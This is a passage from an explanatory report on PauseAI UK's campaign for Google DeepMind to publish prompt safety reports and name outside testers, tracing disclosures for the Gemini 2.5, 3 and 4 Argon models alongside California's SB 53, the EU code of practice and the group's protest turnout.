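After the mock trial, PauseAI UK took the same case to politicians. Volunteers emailed their MPs asking them to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, which the group published on 29 August 2025. The press reported that 60 parliamentarians had signed. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63, along with four civil society organisations.

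### Who signed the letter?

Only 14 of the 63 were MPs, or about 2% of the House of Commons. Another 22 sat in the House of Lords, including the bishops of Leeds and Oxford. The other 27 belonged to the devolved legislatures: ten in Scotland, ten in Northern Ireland and seven in Wales.

The 14 MPs included all four Greens and all four members of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party. Two were Conservatives and one was an independent. Only three came from Labour, the governing party, which could have turned the letter's demands into law.

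Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, warned of "a dangerous race" if companies treated such commitments as optional. Baroness Kidron, who campaigns on children's safety online, said it was important to know when a model was tested and by whom.

The letter repeated the protest's three demands almost word for word: a definition of deployment, a timeline for safety reports, and the names and dates of outside testing. It described the promise on outside evaluators more carefully than PauseAI's first invitation to the protest had, by including the words "as appropriate". But its account of what Google had published stopped in April. It told Hassabis that "only a minimal 'model card' appeared" about a month after the release, and mentioned neither the enlarged card nor the June technical report, which summarised outside tests. The complaint about missing names was still fair, but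 a politician who read only the letter would have thought Google had disclosed less than it had.

In its response to the protest, Google admitted to TIME that the UK AI Security Institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release. Google's handling of its next models is a better test of whether the campaign worked.

### Did the safety reports come sooner?

They did, although the latest case is harder to judge.

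| Model | First users outside Google | Model card or safety report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, the public | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025, paying subscribers | 1 August 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025, the public | November 2025 | At most 12 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026, the public | February 2026 | Within the month |
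| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, vetted organisations | 13 October 2026 | 13 days |

Google had already published a model card on release day once before the politicians wrote to Hassabis. It did so four weeks earlier for Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that spends longer reasoning before it answers.

A report published promptly can still be provisional. Google later disclosed in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that it could not at first rule out that Deep Think had reached a critical capability level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but concluded after further analysis that Deep Think had not. PauseAI's second demand covers when a company publishes its first report, but not what the company should do if its conclusions later change.

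Gemini 3.1 Pro was an update to Gemini 3 Pro, and Google's policy is less demanding for updates. Google runs its tests for severe risks on the first external deployment of a new frontier model. It assesses the risks of later versions only if it finds "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". This sensibly avoids repeating work, but it leaves Google to decide which updates need another assessment.

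None of this meets PauseAI's request for a timeline, because a company that usually reports quickly can stop doing so without breaking a promise.

### Is a limited release a deployment?

Google released Gemini 4 Argon very differently from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company was withholding the model from the public for the time being. *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) reported that the only outsiders who could use it were members of the Fairwind Program, Google's scheme for vetted cybersecurity organisations. More than 650 had signed up, including the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Thousands of Google employees were already using the model.

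The exact day the first members got access is slightly unclear. Riley wrote that the rollout began on 30 September, but Google's announcement, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), used the phrase "rolling out soon". The safety report followed on 13 October, when *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced Google's approach.

This was much closer to the small trial Google had described when it defended the "experimental" label in 2025. It also exposes a weakness in PauseAI's first demand. Under the letter's definition, "when a model is publicly accessible, it is deployed", so giving Argon to Fairwind members was not a deployment, and a report 13 days later was not late.

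Yet the Fairwind members had a riskier version of the model. Riley reported that they and Google's internal teams got Argon without its cybersecurity guardrails, so that they could use it to find and fix weaknesses. Google was still strengthening its safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks and weapons development. Vetting lowers the risk, but 650 organisations have a lot of accounts to protect. A definition based only on public access would not cover this kind of release.

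### Did Google name its testers?

Google was more open about outside testing of Gemini 3 Pro than it had been with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In its launch announcement on 18 November 2025, it said it had given the UK AI Security Institute early access and had obtained independent assessments from Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. It had named the same three testers for Gemini 2.5 Pro to TIME in August, five months after that model's release.

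The safety report itself refers only to "specialist independent groups". Google wrote that it chose them for their expertise and that they used their own methods. It summarised some of what they found:

- Testers of chemical and biological risks found that the model might save time for people with technical training. It gave people with less training minimal help and sometimes made them do worse, because its answers lacked detail.
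- Testers of radiological and nuclear risks rated its potential for misuse as "moderate", the second of four steps on a scale that runs from minimal to catastrophic. They judged its answers too incomplete to give an attacker significant help.

Google wrote that the outside findings on Gemini 3 Pro "informed the CCL determination", its decision on whether the model had reached a critical capability level. Google relied on that decision when it judged the model acceptable for deployment. The outside tests described in Gemini 2.5 Pro's technical report used a version that came out six weeks after the public release. If Google's account is right, the company had corrected the main fault behind PauseAI's complaint about paragraph I.

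Google gave no dates for the outside tests, though, and the testers examined only "a similar earlier version" of the model. Google also ran its own full set of weapons tests on an earlier version, then did limited extra checks on the final model. It argued that the final version was not materially more capable. That may well be true, and testing each finished model from scratch would delay every release, but outsiders have to rely on Google's claim.

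Readers also have to take Google's word for what the testers concluded. Google reported that their work "confirmed the effectiveness of the current approach" to assessing risk, but the report doesn't show which group said what or whether any group disagreed. Google had met the part of PauseAI's third demand about naming the testers, but not the request for exact testing dates.

Successive reports are also hard to compare. Deep Think crossed Google's early-warning threshold for weapons, but Gemini 3 Pro did not. Between the two reports, Google revised its Frontier Safety Framework, describing the new version as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". Even if the new threshold is better, readers can't easily tell how much of the change in results came from the model and how much from the threshold.

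The cybersecurity results were less reassuring. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges on Google's original benchmark, compared with 6 for the final version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it solved none of 13 newer challenges from start to finish. It stayed above the early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, but Google judged it to be below the critical level.

On 11 December 2025, DeepMind announced a wider partnership with the UK AI Security Institute and named several of its other testing partners. The new agreement mainly covered joint research, including how to monitor a model's reasoning and how AI affects people's emotions and the economy. It also gave the institute closer access to DeepMind's models and ideas. The agreement did not publicly commit DeepMind to submitting every new Gemini model for testing by a fixed time before release. PauseAI would need such a commitment to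 check whether Google was keeping its word.

By the time of Gemini 4 Argon, Google's reports regularly covered outside testing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long, compared with seven for the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card. It has a general section on independent external testing, another on work with other third parties, and separate sections on outside tests for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, each about a page long. According to Riley, Google was also taking part in a voluntary US government process that gives officials access to models before release. This is relevant to the Seoul commitments, under which the US government counts as Google's home government.

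### New legal duties

While PauseAI was asking Google to keep a voluntary promise, lawmakers elsewhere were turning similar promises into law.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) comes closest to PauseAI's demands. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

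The Act also defines "deploy", the word at the centre of the dispute in London. A company deploys a model when it makes it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. An "experimental" release to millions of users would clearly count. Giving Argon to 650 organisations that want to use it to defend their networks arguably would too. The 13 days between that release and the full safety report do not show that Google broke the law, since the Act requires only summaries, which a company can publish in a shorter document. But under SB 53 a company can't assume that its duty to publish begins only when the general public gets access.

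SB 53 falls short of the third demand because it does not require a company to use outside testers, name them or say when they tested. A developer could comply by writing that no third party took part, much as it could under the "if at all" wording of the Seoul commitments.

The European Union went further on testing but less far on publication. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Google announced at the end of July that it would sign. Under the code's safety chapter, companies send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each of their riskiest models, normally by the time the model goes on the market. They must also use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Companies need only publish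 a summary of the report, and only if that would help to assess or reduce the risks.

Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro shows signs of the code's influence. In it, the company refers to its "systemic risk assessment and mitigation processes" and its "risk acceptance criteria", terms that nobody at the King's Cross protest had asked for. "Systemic risk" is the AI Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models, and the code requires companies to set criteria for accepting it.

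The UK had passed no comparable law by spring 2026, when PauseAI UK was still campaigning for the government to introduce an AI bill. In the United States, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. Companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026, a day before Google announced Argon. That was long after Google had made its changes with Gemini 3 Pro, so the accord can't explain them.

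### Did the protest cause any of this?

One sequence of events suggests that PauseAI UK may have influenced Google. Google did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, and PauseAI UK complained publicly. Less than three months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model. PauseAI UK's review of the year called this sequence notable but did not say that the letter caused it.

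Another explanation for the sequence is that Google may have gone back to its usual practice once it was no longer rushing out an experimental model. Fortune (2025) reported before the protest that Google had given the institute earlier generations of Gemini to evaluate, and Gemini 2.5 Pro looks like the exception. Gemini 3 Pro was also better at hacking than its predecessor, which gave Google its own reasons to want government specialists to examine it.

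Google had begun disclosing more information well before the protest. According to PauseAI's timeline, journalists were already asking about the missing model card and the British institute in early April 2025. Google had published both cards and the technical report by the time the protesters gathered, so the protest could not have prompted their publication.

The new laws also had origins separate from the protest. Work on the EU code began in 2024. Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 53, added its reporting requirements in July 2025, after a group of experts convened by the governor had recommended more transparency. These rules carried penalties and applied to a company that wanted to keep selling its models in the EU and California. The sixty protesters in Handyside Street could only embarrass Google DeepMind, and only slightly, because few outlets covered them.

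Regulators and journalists also wanted prompt reports and outside testing, so Google's progress on those could be a response to any of them or to PauseAI. PauseAI's influence would be easier to identify in Google's response to two requests that were much more distinctive to the group, a public definition of deployment and a fixed timetable for every future model. PauseAI UK does not claim to have won either.

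The campaign's clearest effect was probably Google's disclosure on 29 August. Google had not answered *Fortune*'s question about the British institute in April, but it answered TIME, which was reporting on the letter. The signatures of 60 politicians quite likely made the question harder to ignore. The protest contributed only indirectly, by giving PauseAI UK a worked-out case, some press coverage and a group of volunteers who had just spent a weekend learning to campaign.

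### PauseAI UK's results and the march of February 2026

PauseAI UK counts its access to politicians among its main achievements. In October 2025 it screened a documentary in Parliament about SB 1047, an earlier Californian AI bill. In December it helped organise a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where MPs can question ministers but cannot pass laws. It sent every MP a memo beforehand and drafted some of the speeches. Several MPs who had signed the letter spoke. By spring 2026 it was proposing an amendment to a cybersecurity bill so that the UK AI Security Institute would be told about attacks that use AI in new ways. It had also started a campaign to make AI companies liable for harm.

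This is progress for a group that relied largely on one person's work a year earlier. But the progress is mostly in being heard, whereas PauseAI UK's main goal is an international halt to frontier AI development. Its finances were also fragile, as it cost about £100,000 a year to run and the international organisation had agreed to fund it only until the end of June 2026.

Attendance grew faster than the budget. In February 2026 about 300 people marched through King's Cross past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies, five times as many as attended the mock trial. PauseAI UK called it the largest protest ever to focus exclusively on the risks of AI. It organised the march with Pull the Plug, a newer group concerned with the harms AI is already causing, and said the two groups were equally represented. That would make PauseAI's own share about 150, two and a half times the June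 turnout.

PauseAI UK estimates that attendance at its protests has doubled very roughly every seven months. Growth from about 20 people in May 2024 to its half of the February march does give a doubling time close to seven months. But the estimate rests on a handful of events, and an international conference boosted attendance at one of them, the June protest, by bringing volunteers to London. PauseAI UK next aimed for a protest at least twice the size of the February march, and it again planned to hold a conference first to build the crowd.
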